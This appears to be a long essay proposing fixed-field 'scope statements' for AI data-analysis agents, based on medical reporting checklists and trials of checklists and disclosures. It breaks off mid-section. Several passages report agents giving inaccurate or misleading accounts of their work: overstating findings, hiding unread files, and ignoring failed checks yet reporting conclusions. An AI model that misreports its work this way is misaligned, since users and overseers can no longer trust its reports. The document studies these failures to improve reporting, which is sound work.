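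The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* repeated the careers test. The fast modes of Copilot and Gemini answered with stereotypes, while ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code and found the duplicates. Copilot and Gemini did the same after the tester switched them to their slower reasoning models. All these trials used one or two files and a handful of attempts, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

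Frailey then removed the obvious clue by having Claude write 1,000 different answers, which he assigned to countries at random. When he asked for a new comparison, Claude ran its code and reported "real but moderate" differences, all of which were due to chance. No scope statement could have revealed this error, because Claude had used all 1,000 answers and an accurate statement would only have shown that. To detect the error, a reader would have needed a statistical test of whether randomly assigned country labels produce differences of the same size.

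### Survey weights and failed checks

In many official surveys, each record carries a weight, the number of people in the population it represents. Analysts need the weights because surveys deliberately oversample some groups. An agent that uses every record can still give the wrong answer for the country if it counts each record equally.

*Design-Based Variance Estimation for Modern Heterogeneity-Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (2026) shows how large the error can be. The paper uses NHANES data to estimate how much an American rule on insurance for young adults raised coverage. The estimate is 6.5 percentage points without survey weights and 9.6 with them. Weighting changes how much each record counts but not the number of records, so the sample size does not reveal the difference. Only the weighted estimate has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so the choice also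 affects whether the rule appears to have worked.

AI analysts must handle survey weights correctly to do policy work, and the research firm Mathematica built a test of this. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) gave models 35 tasks using records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Models had to filter records, apply weights and estimate population figures or causal effects. Models that could only reason about the questions, without data or code, made large errors. In a companion post with the same title, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that models that could run code were 75% to 92% accurate on descriptive tasks. With code, ChatGPT 5.1 solved all the causal tasks but not all the population estimates. Poorly labelled variables lowered every model's accuracy.

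Nigenda and colleagues report accuracy by type of task, not by cause of error, so their figures do not show how often a model omitted the survey weights. The figures also do not show whether the models' written reports disclosed the method. Still, between 8% and 25% of the descriptive answers were wrong in tasks where the sample size alone would have been little help in judging correctness. A scope statement for survey data would need an entry such as "weights: none". A survey statistician who read that entry would reject a population estimate, but a manager who had never heard of weights might take it for a technical detail.

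Human analysts also make this mistake. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review of models built on health surveys, finds that developers often ignore the weights and the rest of the sampling design, and proposes a nine-step checklist.

Reports can also contain a warning that the agent did not act on. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on industrial quality problems with a series of checks, each determining whether the next step is valid. For example, an index of how reliably a factory meets its specifications is meaningful only if production is stable. In 18 tasks, a control chart showed that production was unstable, so the agent should have changed course. The agents calculated the index anyway in 216 of 234 attempts.

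Experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents and estimated that the reports based conclusions on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where a check had failed (uncertainty range 31% to 61%). In most of the other cases, the report left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. If an agent states both the failed check and the conclusion, a data-quality entry such as "control chart: unstable" gives a quality engineer reason to discard the result. Other readers would probably need the entry to explain what the failed check means for the result.

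### Who would notice each error

The table applies when the agent has filled in every field accurately and in detail. It includes the example from Yan and colleagues in which an agent lost a year of data in a join.

| Error | Accurate entry | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Filter ignored by the query tool | Records removed: 0 | Any reader |
| Year lost in a join | Years present after the join | Any reader who knows the question |
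| Identical answers from all countries | 400 distinct answers, all found in both countries | Any reader |
| 184 eyes lost at a cut-off | Exact rule, and eyes on the boundary | An expert |
| Survey weights not applied | Weights: none | An expert |
| Index calculated for an unstable process | Control chart: unstable | An expert |
| Number of injections wrongly put in the model | 5,978 eyes | Nobody |
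| Results from an undisclosed second attempt | 5,794 eyes | Nobody, on this point |
| Chance differences presented as real | 1,000 answers, none excluded | Nobody |

A shorter form would hide several more of the errors in the table. If it included only the sample size, no one could see the duplicated survey answers or the missing weights. But even a longer form would not show the last three errors, because they lie in the model, the choice of run or the interpretation, and do not change the scope of the data.

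The difference between experts and other readers matters because people often turn to an AI analyst when they have no expert. Wu and colleagues conclude that such agents mainly benefit experienced analysts, who can check the code quickly, and are risky for novices. For the errors in the middle of the table, a scope statement would also mainly help experts unless someone explained the entries in plain language, for instance by adding that an unweighted figure does not describe the population. The table also cannot show how common each error is, since the researchers chose many of these cases for being instructive.

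### Computed numbers and claims about reading

Sonnet 4.6 reported its computed results accurately in nearly all runs, whereas the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested usually misled the user when they had left files unread. Perhaps agents report a number accurately when a tool has just printed it, but report badly when they have to work out what they skipped. If so, a scope statement should consist of numbers that code prints, such as rows loaded and rows removed, so that the agent only has to copy them.

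This is a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in more than the type of claim. They tested different models. Wu and colleagues supplied a single table that people had already cleaned, so there were no unread files to conceal. Their prompt also asked specifically for the sample size, while Smyth and colleagues asked agents in general terms how they had scoped the review. The better reporting may therefore have come from the specific request, which would support using fixed fields.

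In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by an AI research system. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of those that combined the two. They checked whether each statement was true, but not whether the system had read the paper it cited, so a confirmed statement may cite a paper the system never opened.

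Kucharski's second test is more direct evidence against the hypothesis. Copilot reported large differences between the five countries even though its keyword counts were identical for all of them, so a printed number does not guarantee an accurate report. A fair test would run one agent on the same folder many times and, in half of the runs, have a tool print a count such as "files opened: 74 of 240" before the final report. If only those reports were accurate, the printed count would probably be the reason.

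## What a scope statement for an AI analysis would contain

Medical researchers who reuse data that others collected have already worked out what readers need to know about it. STROBE, the checklist for observational studies, and RECORD, its extension to routinely collected data, cover most of the fields that a scope statement would need. The table lists fields based on their items, with example entries for the shop owner who asked how sales had developed over three years. The last column shows entries that sound like answers but contain nothing the owner can check.

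| Field | Medical item behind it | Adequate entry | Evasive entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and place | Type of data, database and region in the title or abstract (RECORD 1.1, 1.2) | Order files of one shop; only the 2025 file used | Company sales data |
| Period | Time frame in the title or abstract (RECORD 1.2); relevant dates (STROBE 5) | Asked: January 2023 to December 2025. Present: 1 January to 31 December 2025 | The last few years |
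| Selection rule | Codes or algorithms that select the population (RECORD 6.1) | Order date from 1 January to 31 December 2025, both days included; refunds included | Relevant orders |
| Records at each stage | Numbers at each stage, with reasons (STROBE 13) | 36,000 in the folder; 24,000 not loaded; 700 dropped for unreadable dates; 11,300 analysed | More than 11,000 orders |
| Joined tables | Numbers linked at each stage (RECORD 6.3) | No tables joined | Data combined |
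| Cleaning | Data cleaning methods (RECORD 12.2) | Dates read as day/month/year; no duplicate order numbers found | Standard cleaning applied |
| Quality problems and filters | Filtering by data quality (RECORD 13.1) | Most card sales absent for two weeks in March 2025; weeks kept | Data quality was good |
| Missing values | Number missing for each variable, and how the authors dealt with them (STROBE 12, 14) | Sale amount: none missing in the 11,300 orders | Few missing values |
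| Available but unused | Access to the database (RECORD 12.1), in part | 2023 and 2024 files, not opened | All relevant data considered |

### From medical items to fields

RECORD puts the region and time frame in the title or abstract, where readers see them before the findings. Benchimol and colleagues cite as a model a colonoscopy study whose title includes the year, 2010, and the source, "Comprehensive French Health Insurance Data". Anyone who sees that title in a list of search results knows that the study covers one country and one year. In an AI report, the first sentence of the answer should show the scope, because the owner may read no further. "Sales were higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first" shows that the answer covers one year, even to an owner who never reaches the form.

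The selection rule has to be exact enough for someone else to apply it. Benchimol and colleagues reprint a passage from a Canadian study of inflammatory bowel disease. A child who had had an endoscopy counted as a patient after four outpatient visits or two hospital stays for the disease within three years, while a child who had not had one needed seven visits or three stays. Another researcher could not have rebuilt the group from the phrase "children with inflammatory bowel disease" alone. An agent can meet this standard easily, because it has already written the rule as code and can copy the line into the form.

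Cleaning is easy to describe vaguely. One example in RECORD comes from a study that linked infection records to records of children in intensive care. The researchers listed the values they had replaced with blanks, including patient numbers such as "9999999999" and names such as "Baby" and "Twin 1". If kept, a dummy number could have made unrelated children look like the same patient. The researchers also reported how complete the identifiers were, for example 85% for the National Health Service number in one dataset. An agent that writes only "standard cleaning applied" does not disclose how it cleaned the data or how much was missing afterwards.

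Agents often have to join tables, such as orders and customers. Medical researchers call this linkage, and Benchimol and colleagues want readers to be able to work out what proportion of each database the researchers linked. A scope statement would give the number of rows in each table before the join and the number after it. In the case described by Yan and colleagues, where a join removed a whole year of records, these counts would have shown a drop, but only a count by year would have shown which records were missing.

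Removing poor data can change whom a result describes. Researchers who use Medicare claims often exclude people enrolled in health maintenance organisations, a type of managed care plan, because the data lack records of their treatment. This is sensible, but the results then describe only people outside such plans. In the shop, dropping the two weeks in March when the card terminal failed would make the first half of the year shorter than the second, while keeping them would leave the first half without most card sales from those weeks. An analyst can correct for either problem, but the owner needs to know what the agent did.

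RECORD also has an item on how much of a database the researchers could access. A British database of general practice records limited projects under one type of licence to 100,000 people, which forced one team to change its study design. An agent may hit a similar limit without noticing, such as when a query tool returns only the first 1,000 rows. The scope statement should therefore take the number of available records from the full source, not from the rows the tool returned.

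### Sums that a reader can check

Two formulas connect the counts:

records analysed = records available − records removed at each step

coverage = records analysed ÷ records available

For the shop, 36,000 − 24,000 − 700 = 11,300, and coverage is 11,300 ÷ 36,000, or 31%. If the entries do not add up, the owner can tell without opening a file that at least one is wrong.

The sum works only if the agent counts each removed record once. Suppose it also had to drop 300 orders without a price, and 100 of those were among the 700 with unreadable dates. If the agent checks dates first, it removes 700 orders and then 200. If it checks prices first, it removes 300 and then 600. The total is 900 either way, but an agent that reports 700 and 300 will appear to have removed 1,000. The form therefore has to list the steps in order. In the *RECORD-PE* statement, which extends RECORD to research on medicines,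 Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) ask authors for the order in which they applied their entry criteria.

A reader also needs to know what counts as a record. The lung cancer study that RECORD uses as a model began with 161,401 patients but 163,379 diagnoses, because some patients had two cancers more than a year apart. Subtracting diagnoses from patients would give a meaningless total. A sales file may have one row for each order or one for each product in an order. If each product has its own row, "11,300 records" could mean far fewer orders.

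The result depends most on which records the agent treats as available. If it counts only those in the file it loaded, the calculation is 12,000 − 700 = 11,300 and coverage is 94%. The arithmetic is correct but leaves out the two unopened files. The form therefore has to define the starting number as all the records the user supplied, whether or not the agent opens the files containing them. If the agent cannot count the records in an unopened file, it can at least give the number of files.

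Low coverage can be justified. The lung cancer study kept only 29% of its patients, but the exclusions were deliberate and the paper shows how they were made. The shop analysis covered a similar share of orders, 31%, but the agent never looked at most of the rest. A scope statement should therefore separate records that the agent examined and excluded from records that it never examined. Given only a single percentage, readers could mistake a careful selection for a careless one, or the reverse.

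The check for the period compares the dates the user asked about with the first and last dates in the analysed data. The owner, who asked about January 2023 to December 2025, would see that the data begin in January 2025. This comparison can miss a gap in the middle. If the agent had loaded the files for 2023 and 2025 but not 2024, the first and last dates would still match the request. Order counts for each year would reveal the missing data. Monthly counts would reveal shorter gaps, although the card failure might still go unnoticed because cash sales continued.

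### How small gaps compound

Small gaps in several variables can together exclude many records from an analysis. Suppose a calculation needs five variables, each missing in 5% of records, and the gaps are independent, meaning that a record without one value is no more likely than others to lack another. About 77% of records (0.95⁵) would then be complete, leaving about 8,740 of 11,300 orders. With ten such variables, 60% would be complete.

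Missing values in real data are seldom independent. If five variables are each missing from 5% of orders, 95% of the records are complete when the same orders lack all five values, but only 75% are when no order lacks more than one. "No variable had more than 5% missing" would be true in both cases, so the form should include the number of complete records as well as the number missing for each variable.

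Many statistical functions leave out incomplete records by default, so an AI agent may load 11,300 orders, report that number, and fit its model to 8,740. The record count in a scope statement has to come from the data used in the calculation behind the result.

If the agent instead replaces each missing value with the average, the count stays at 11,300 records and doesn't show that some of the values are estimates. Under STROBE, authors should explain how they addressed missing data. In a scope statement, an entry such as "delivery cost: 565 missing, replaced by the average" would be enough.

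### The agent that missed 2,765 records

A case from a test of AI agents shows why the last field in the table matters. The test, *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), has 210 tasks on preparing and analysing business data. In one task, an agent had to select records by education requirement. It correctly filtered them with a column called Education Requirement. It was also supposed to look for further matches in a free-text column called Job Description and then apply more complex rules to that text, but its plan included neither step.

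The agent analysed only 9,073 of the 11,838 records it should have included, missing 2,765 (23%). Lei and colleagues call the sample biased and consider everything that followed invalid. The agent scored one point out of four for this part of the task. Records that mention education only in the description may well differ from the rest, so the remaining 77% cannot be assumed to represent the full set.

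The entries below show what the agent might have written in a scope statement, based on the published account of the case. They compare a form that covers only the data used with one that also covers what else was available.

| Field | Form on data used | Form on data used and unused |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Education Requirement column meets the condition | Education Requirement column meets the condition |
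| Records analysed | 9,073 | 9,073 |
| Columns that could identify matches | Not on the form | Education Requirement; Job Description |
| Available but unused | Not on the form | Job Description, not searched |
| Likely effect | Not on the form | Unknown number of matches absent |

Every entry on the shorter form is true, and the form looks complete. The longer form would lead a reader familiar with job advertisements to ask why the agent ignored the description. But even the longer form would not contain the number 11,838. Lei and colleagues know that number because the people who wrote the task worked out the correct selection in advance. An agent would have to search the descriptions to find it. If the agent had treated the matches it found as the records available, it would have reported 100% coverage.

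The field for unused data can also become too long to be useful. The analysis tasks in DAComp average about four tables and 85 columns. A list of 80 unused columns would include Job Description, but few readers would spot it. One compromise would be to list every unused file and table, but only those unused columns that contain free text or concern the same subject as the selection rule. Software can identify a free-text column, but deciding whether two columns concern the same subject takes judgement.

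Lei and colleagues class the case as a failure of planning and preparation. Averaged over four models from 2025, such failures made up about a fifth of all failures in the analysis tasks, while failures of execution and calculation made up 59%. These categories do not separate scope errors from other errors. For example, failures of execution include both a badly written filter, which is a scope error, and an average price calculated without weighting by revenue, which is not.

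### Why fixed fields might help, and why they might not

Readers will notice that a report in ordinary prose leaves out the time window only if they know it should be there, but anyone can see an empty box beside "last date present". A scope statement would therefore be stricter about where information goes than the medical guidelines it borrows from. Benchimol and colleagues advise authors to address every item but do not prescribe where in the article to do so, so a reader may have to search the whole paper to establish that something is missing.

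Fixed fields also make vague claims specific enough to check. "I reviewed the sales data" could mean the AI opened one file or all three, but anyone with the execution record can check "Files opened: 3 of 3".

The benefit depends on what authors must enter in the field. In 2024, authors submitting papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had to complete a checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reprints. Its first question is whether the main claims "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and give a justification. Someone who has overstated the scope without realising it will answer yes. If authors instead had to give the number of records and the dates they cover, the same person might discover the mistake while looking them up.

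The main reason for doubt is that the agent that makes an error also fills in the form. According to Lei and colleagues, the agent in the DAComp case never considered searching the job descriptions, so it could have written "none" under "available but unused" without intending to mislead. That entry would be worse than a blank because it would look like the result of a check. Trials have tested whether checklists change what human authors report, but those authors usually have colleagues or reviewers who know the field, while the shop owner may have only the agent.

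This problem affects some fields more than others. Software could take row counts, dates, missing values and the names of unopened files from the files and the execution record. Deciding whether an unused column matters to the question, or whether a dip in March reflects weak trade or a broken card terminal, requires judgement. The form should accept "not checked" as an answer in fields that require judgement. Otherwise an agent that has not looked must leave the field blank or write "none", and a system that rejects incomplete forms would push it towards "none".

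An adequate form for the scope statement would require a number instead of free text wherever possible, and it would treat "0", "not checked" and "does not apply" as different answers. "Duplicates: 0" means that the agent looked for duplicates and found none. If the entry is "not checked", the total may include duplicates, and the owner should be careful with it.

### What existing AI checklists leave out

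*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a systematic review, lists 27 checklists for work involving AI in health care alone from 2020 to 2025. Three recent ones deal with generative AI or large language models, the technology behind today's agents. They cover how people report their use or study of AI, and none would have shown the owner that two of the three files were unopened.

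*Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* (Luo, Tham and colleagues, 2025) presents GAMER, a nine-item guideline for reporting the use of generative AI in medical research. Authors report which tool they used and when, how they prompted it, what role it played, which passages it contributed to, how they verified the output and how they protected privacy. No item covers which data the tool analysed. One of the published sentences that Luo and colleagues offer as an example says that ChatGPT's data analysis feature "was used for analyses" and gives its location, but does not mention records or dates.

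Published disclosures can have the same gap. *Vitamin D and calcium status in pre-eclampsia and pregnancy-induced hypertension* followed GAMER and named two AI tools, with their versions. It listed the tasks, which included checking that numbers were consistent, but did not specify which numbers. The omission does little harm there, because the researchers did the main analysis themselves in standard software and also followed STROBE. Luo and colleagues designed GAMER to complement guidelines for particular types of study, and those guidelines cover the data. No other guideline covers the data when an agent answers a shop owner's question.

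*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioural and social science. The checklist's first heading, "Scope of LLM use", refers to the model's role in the project and the degree of automation. The only item on data inputs concerns personal or sensitive information. Another item covers how the model's output is processed, such as filtering out answers in the wrong format, which could reveal some exclusions. No item, even among the optional ones, covers sample size or period.

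*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-written explanations of charts, answers the form's scope item with the task given to the models, the model names and the number of participants in each part of the study. Under personal or sensitive data, it reports that the model processed none. These answers suit the study because the AI wrote material for an experiment and took no part in the statistical analysis. An agent analysing sales could complete the same two items just as fully, with "data analysis" and "no personal data", without disclosing that it had opened only one file.

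Feuerriegel and colleagues also let researchers leave items blank or explain why they do not apply, while the online instructions for GUIDE-LLM tell them to write "N/A". This flexibility makes sense for a checklist that covers uses as different as chatbots in experiments and the coding of interviews. Blank fields would defeat the purpose of a scope statement, because a reader could not tell whether a field did not apply or the agent had left something out.

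The wording of TRIPOD-LLM is much closer to what a scope statement needs. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items for health research. Under the guideline, authors describe their data sources, the dates of the oldest and newest text, their quality checks, how they handled missing data and why they omitted any data. Studies that evaluate a model on patient records also report the flow of data through the study, the key dates and the number of participants in each analysis. Most of these items could go into a scope statement almost unchanged.

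But these items concern the data researchers use to build or test a model. Even if a hospital reported all of them when it evaluated an AI system, a doctor who later asked the system to analyse last year's admissions would not know which admissions it had read. Every new analysis would therefore need its own scope statement.

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research in public administration, comes closest to covering what a scope statement should contain. It recommends that authors report what data they gave the model, how they prepared it, what the model did, and how they processed the output. This would work well when a researcher pastes a fixed set of texts into a prompt, because the model then receives all the data reported. But an agent with access to a folder chooses what to open. The shop owner could truthfully report giving the agent three files with 36,000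 orders, even though it analysed only 11,300 orders from one of them.

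## Randomised trials of checklists on authors and of disclosures on readers

A scope statement helps only if the agent supplies the right information and the reader takes it into account. Medical researchers have tested both steps in trials that randomly gave some authors a checklist or some readers a warning. The scoping review by Blanco and colleagues found 90 studies of ways to improve reporting, but only four were randomised and the other 86 were observational. Observational comparisons cannot easily isolate the effect of a checklist, because a journal that demands checklists may also have stricter editors.

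### Asking authors for a checklist

The largest trial tested an emailed request for a completed checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, followed 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015. For half of the manuscripts, the journal told the authors to fill in a checklist for ARRIVE, the guideline for reporting such research, which has 38 subitems, and to give the page that dealt with each item. If they did not return it, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript proceed. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The other half went through the journal's normal process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

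The journal accepted 332 manuscripts from the checklist group and 340 from the other group. Trained assessors scored each manuscript without knowing its group, and none fulfilled every subitem, a strict standard that the journal's staff had expected hardly any to meet. Only one subitem clearly improved. The share of manuscripts that described how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Reporting of excluded animals, the subitem closest to scope, did not clearly improve. The trial could have missed small gains, because the team had planned it to detect changes about as large as a rise from 30% to 50%.

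Most authors in the checklist group returned the form, but their manuscripts were hardly more complete than the other manuscripts. *Enhancing reporting through structure*, a study of templates for trial protocols, notes that editors and reviewers often overlook completed checklists. An AI agent would probably return its form even more reliably than these authors did, so a completed form would be poor evidence of a complete report.

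A scope statement has one advantage over the ARRIVE checklist, because it contains the information instead of pointing to the pages where it is supposed to be. An author can write "page 6" on the checklist when page 6 has no count of excluded animals, but an agent completing a scope statement has to enter the count.

Authors might also neglect a checklist because it does not fit their study. CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, such as those that assign whole clinics to a treatment, and some authors need to combine several. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested a website that assembled a single checklist for each trial. Editors at 46 journals sent authors to the site when asking for revisions. It randomly gave them a flow diagram either alone or with the customised checklist.

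The revised manuscripts reported 51% of the selected items with the checklist and 47% without it. The data fit reasonably well with effects ranging from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10 (the 95% confidence interval). Both groups had the flow diagram, which is the part of CONSORT that most resembles a scope statement, so the trial does not show whether the diagram works.

The site relied on authors to describe their own studies, and many did so incorrectly. The team excluded 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because the study was not a randomised trial. In almost a quarter of the remaining 197, the authors had picked an extension that did not apply or overlooked one that did. An agent that decides for itself which fields apply could make the same mistake, for example by entering "does not apply" in the field for joined tables after its code had joined two tables.

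### Checks by reviewers and by an expert

Peer reviewers, the outside researchers who assess a manuscript for a journal, could catch what authors leave out. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials of prompting them to do so. In the first, seven journals emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to request any that were missing. Among 243 published articles, those whose reviewers had received the email reported 69.3% of the ten items, against 66.6% for the rest. The second trial used a list from the guideline for trial protocols. Among 178 protocols, those whose reviewers had been reminded reported 46.1% of the listed items, against 45.6% for the rest.

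These are fairly strong negative results, because the confidence intervals exclude gains of more than about 8 and 6 points. The list was short, and the reviewers were already reading the manuscript. But the email only added a task to the reviewers' existing work and did not make any one of them responsible for the result.

Reporting improved more when one person was assigned to check it. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) covers 24 reports of randomised trials that authors had submitted to *BMJ Open* with a completed CONSORT checklist. For half of the reports, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well used the checklist to find what the authors had written on eight core items. He listed what was missing, with examples of good reporting, and the editor sent the list to the authors with the usual reviews. One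 sample request was to specify who did not know which treatment a patient received, instead of just calling the trial double-blind.

Before the check, the manuscripts fulfilled fewer than five of the eight items on average, although each had come with a completed checklist. The final scores were 7.01 in the checked group and 5.68 in the control group. Adjusted for each manuscript's starting score, the difference was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the checked group reached the full score. Only one of the nine revised control manuscripts had a full score, and it had started with one.

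The sample was very small, and a quarter of the manuscripts had no real final score because the journal rejected them after review and never received a revision. There were three in each group. Blanco and colleagues scored each of these as eight minus its starting score, reasoning that a journal does well to reject a badly reported study. Without these six manuscripts, the difference between the groups was 1.75 items. It would have been only 0.03 if the rejected manuscripts had stayed the same in the checked group and become perfect in the control group. That assumption is far-fetched, since only three of the nine revised control manuscripts improved at all.

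A more serious limit is that the assessors scored the same eight items the student had asked for. The trial is good evidence that authors supply a specific missing detail when an editor asks for it in a letter, but it did not measure whether the rest of the report improved.

Two of the eight items were close to scope. One covered the number of participants assigned, treated and analysed, and the other losses and exclusions with their reasons. The groups differed most on four other items, including blinding and the definition of outcomes. With nine revised manuscripts in each group, this could be chance, or the authors may already have reported their numbers well.

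The check took 87 minutes per manuscript on average, or about 11 minutes per item. Few people would spend that long checking a report that an AI agent wrote in five minutes. A routine check of scope statements would have to be much faster, and perhaps software could do it by comparing the entries with the execution record.

### Guidance during the first draft

Authors who receive a checklist from an editor have to revise a finished text. *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested a tool that gave guidance during drafting. Forty-one master's and doctoral students each had four hours to write six parts of a methods section, and each worked from the protocol of a different published trial. For three parts, chosen at random, the text box came with the relevant CONSORT item, bullet points on every detail to report and an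 example. The other three parts had only a blank text box.

The parts written with the tool scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, and those written without it scored 5.0. The tool helped most with trial design (8.1 against 2.7). It also helped with the description of the participants (6.7 against 4.5), the part closest to scope. It made no clear difference for blinding and outcomes, where the students did comparatively well without it. The published articles on the same trials scored about 5.4, but the assessors knew which texts were published and may have judged them differently.

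This is the most encouraging result for fixed fields, because an agent could also have the fields in front of it as it writes. But the conditions were ideal, since two of the researchers supervised the session and every student had a protocol containing most of what the tool asked for. An agent that has lost a year of data in a join has no document recording the loss unless someone gives it the row counts.

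Students also received full marks for a detail the protocol lacked if they wrote that it was missing. A scope statement that allows "not checked" as an answer follows the same rule.

The newest of these trials tested a similar idea under ordinary working conditions and found a smaller difference. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, recruited 130 researchers who were about to write up a study, short of the 206 they had hoped for. Half received a Word template with items from a reporting guideline under each heading, and half received advice on which guideline to use. Only 37 manuscripts could be analysed. Those from the template group fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% in the other group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −5 to 18 percentage points.

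The trial had too few manuscripts to show whether the template was useless or fairly useful. Both groups also knew that experts would check their manuscripts, which may have led authors without the template to take more care than usual. Many authors may have barely used the template, since only 10 of the 18 who were given it reported using the guideline it was built on. An operator who builds the fields into an agent's software largely avoids the problem of low use.

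Even experts found it hard to agree on whether authors had reported an item. The two assessors spent an average of an hour or more per manuscript settling their disagreements, often about whether information was clear and complete. A field that takes a number or a date would lead to fewer such disagreements than an item that authors answer in prose.

### How firm the pattern is

The table converts the results to percentages of the maximum score. It omits the ARRIVE trial, which had no comparable overall score.

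| What the researchers tried | Texts analysed | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customised checklist at revision | 197 | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial reports | 243 | 3 | −3 to 8 |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial protocols | 178 | 1 | −5 to 6 |
| Expert check with written requests | 24 | 18 | 4 to 32 |
| Writing tool in a supervised session | 41 | 21 | 15 to 27 |
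| Article template without supervision | 37 | 7 | −5 to 18 |

Requests and reminders did little to improve reporting, and the trials were large enough to rule out big average gains. The evidence that checks and writing tools do more is weaker. It comes mainly from 24 manuscripts and a classroom exercise, and the template trial did not confirm the benefit.

The intervals for the expert check and the reminders overlap. The result for the expert check is about 15 points higher than that of the first reminder trial, with an interval from roughly 0 to 30 if the two are treated as independent. This comparison is rough because the researchers scored different lists of items. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that merely requiring a checklist would achieve little than that an expert check would achieve much.

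Both expectations are less certain for AI agents. Struthers and colleagues suggest that authors may lack the time or motivation to use a guideline, or may not fully understand it. An agent can fill in nine fields in seconds, so a simple instruction may achieve more with agents than with people. But an agent may be unable to identify what it excluded, whereas human authors can usually look up their own exclusions when an editor asks.

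### Changing the caveat or changing the conclusion

Even if the agent fills in every field correctly, the shop owner may still read "Sales rose" and disregard the form. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested a similar situation with 300 clinicians. Each read the abstract of one systematic review, a study that gathers the results of earlier studies, and every abstract favoured a treatment. Half of the clinicians saw a version with up to two sentences on the review's limitations. In one abstract, the added text listed small samples, weak methods and two studies that had closed early, but the abstract still ended with its original conclusion that the treatment significantly improved patients' response.

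The clinicians who saw the limitations rated their confidence in the results at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for those who did not. The largest drop within the confidence interval was 0.7 points. The two groups were also about equally likely to think that the treatment could benefit patients and that the findings could influence their practice.

These readers had all published clinical trials and were already sceptical. Some could probably infer the weaknesses from the rest of the abstract, since both versions of the example disclosed that the review covered only 286 patients in four trials. Less expert readers might have learned more from the added sentences. The study also measured trust, not understanding. Nobody asked the clinicians which patients the results covered, which is the kind of question a scope statement should help readers answer. A shop owner could learn from the form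 that a sales figure covers one year without changing how much they trust it.

Rewording the conclusion had more effect. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) rewrote abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They removed spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. According to the systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, on a scale of 0 to 10, researchers who read the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial than those who read the rewritten versions, even though they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous.

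The effect was larger among patients and carers who read news stories. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues recruited 900 members of an online community. The three trials covered news about animal or laboratory research, early human trials and later randomised trials. Half read a real story with the names removed, and half read a rewritten version. The rewriting changed every headline, removed spin and added cautions, such as a note that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells gain approval for patients. Readers of the rewritten stories thought the treatment was less likely to help. Their average ratings were 5.8 rather than 7.5 in the first trial, 5.8 rather than 7.6 in the second and 4.9 rather than 7.2 in the third.

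These drops of about two points are far larger than the 0.2-point drop in the trial of limitations sections. The comparison is only suggestive, because the readers differed and the researchers had chosen stories with a lot of spin. They also changed the claims and the cautions together, so we can't tell how much the cautions contributed. Still, the results fit the idea that readers take their message from the main claim, and that a caveat beside an unchanged claim does little to correct it. If so, "Sales were higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first" would be less likely to mislead the shop owner than "Sales rose" with an accurate form below it.

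### Warnings about biased advice

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied conflicts of interest in which an adviser gains from giving bad advice. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds. Others acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

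The researchers paid one group of advisers for accurate estimates and paid the other two groups more when the estimator guessed high. In one of those two groups, a line in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the arrangement. The jars held an average of $18.16.

| What advisers earned money for | Disclosed to the estimator | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 |
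| High estimates | No | $20.16 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 |

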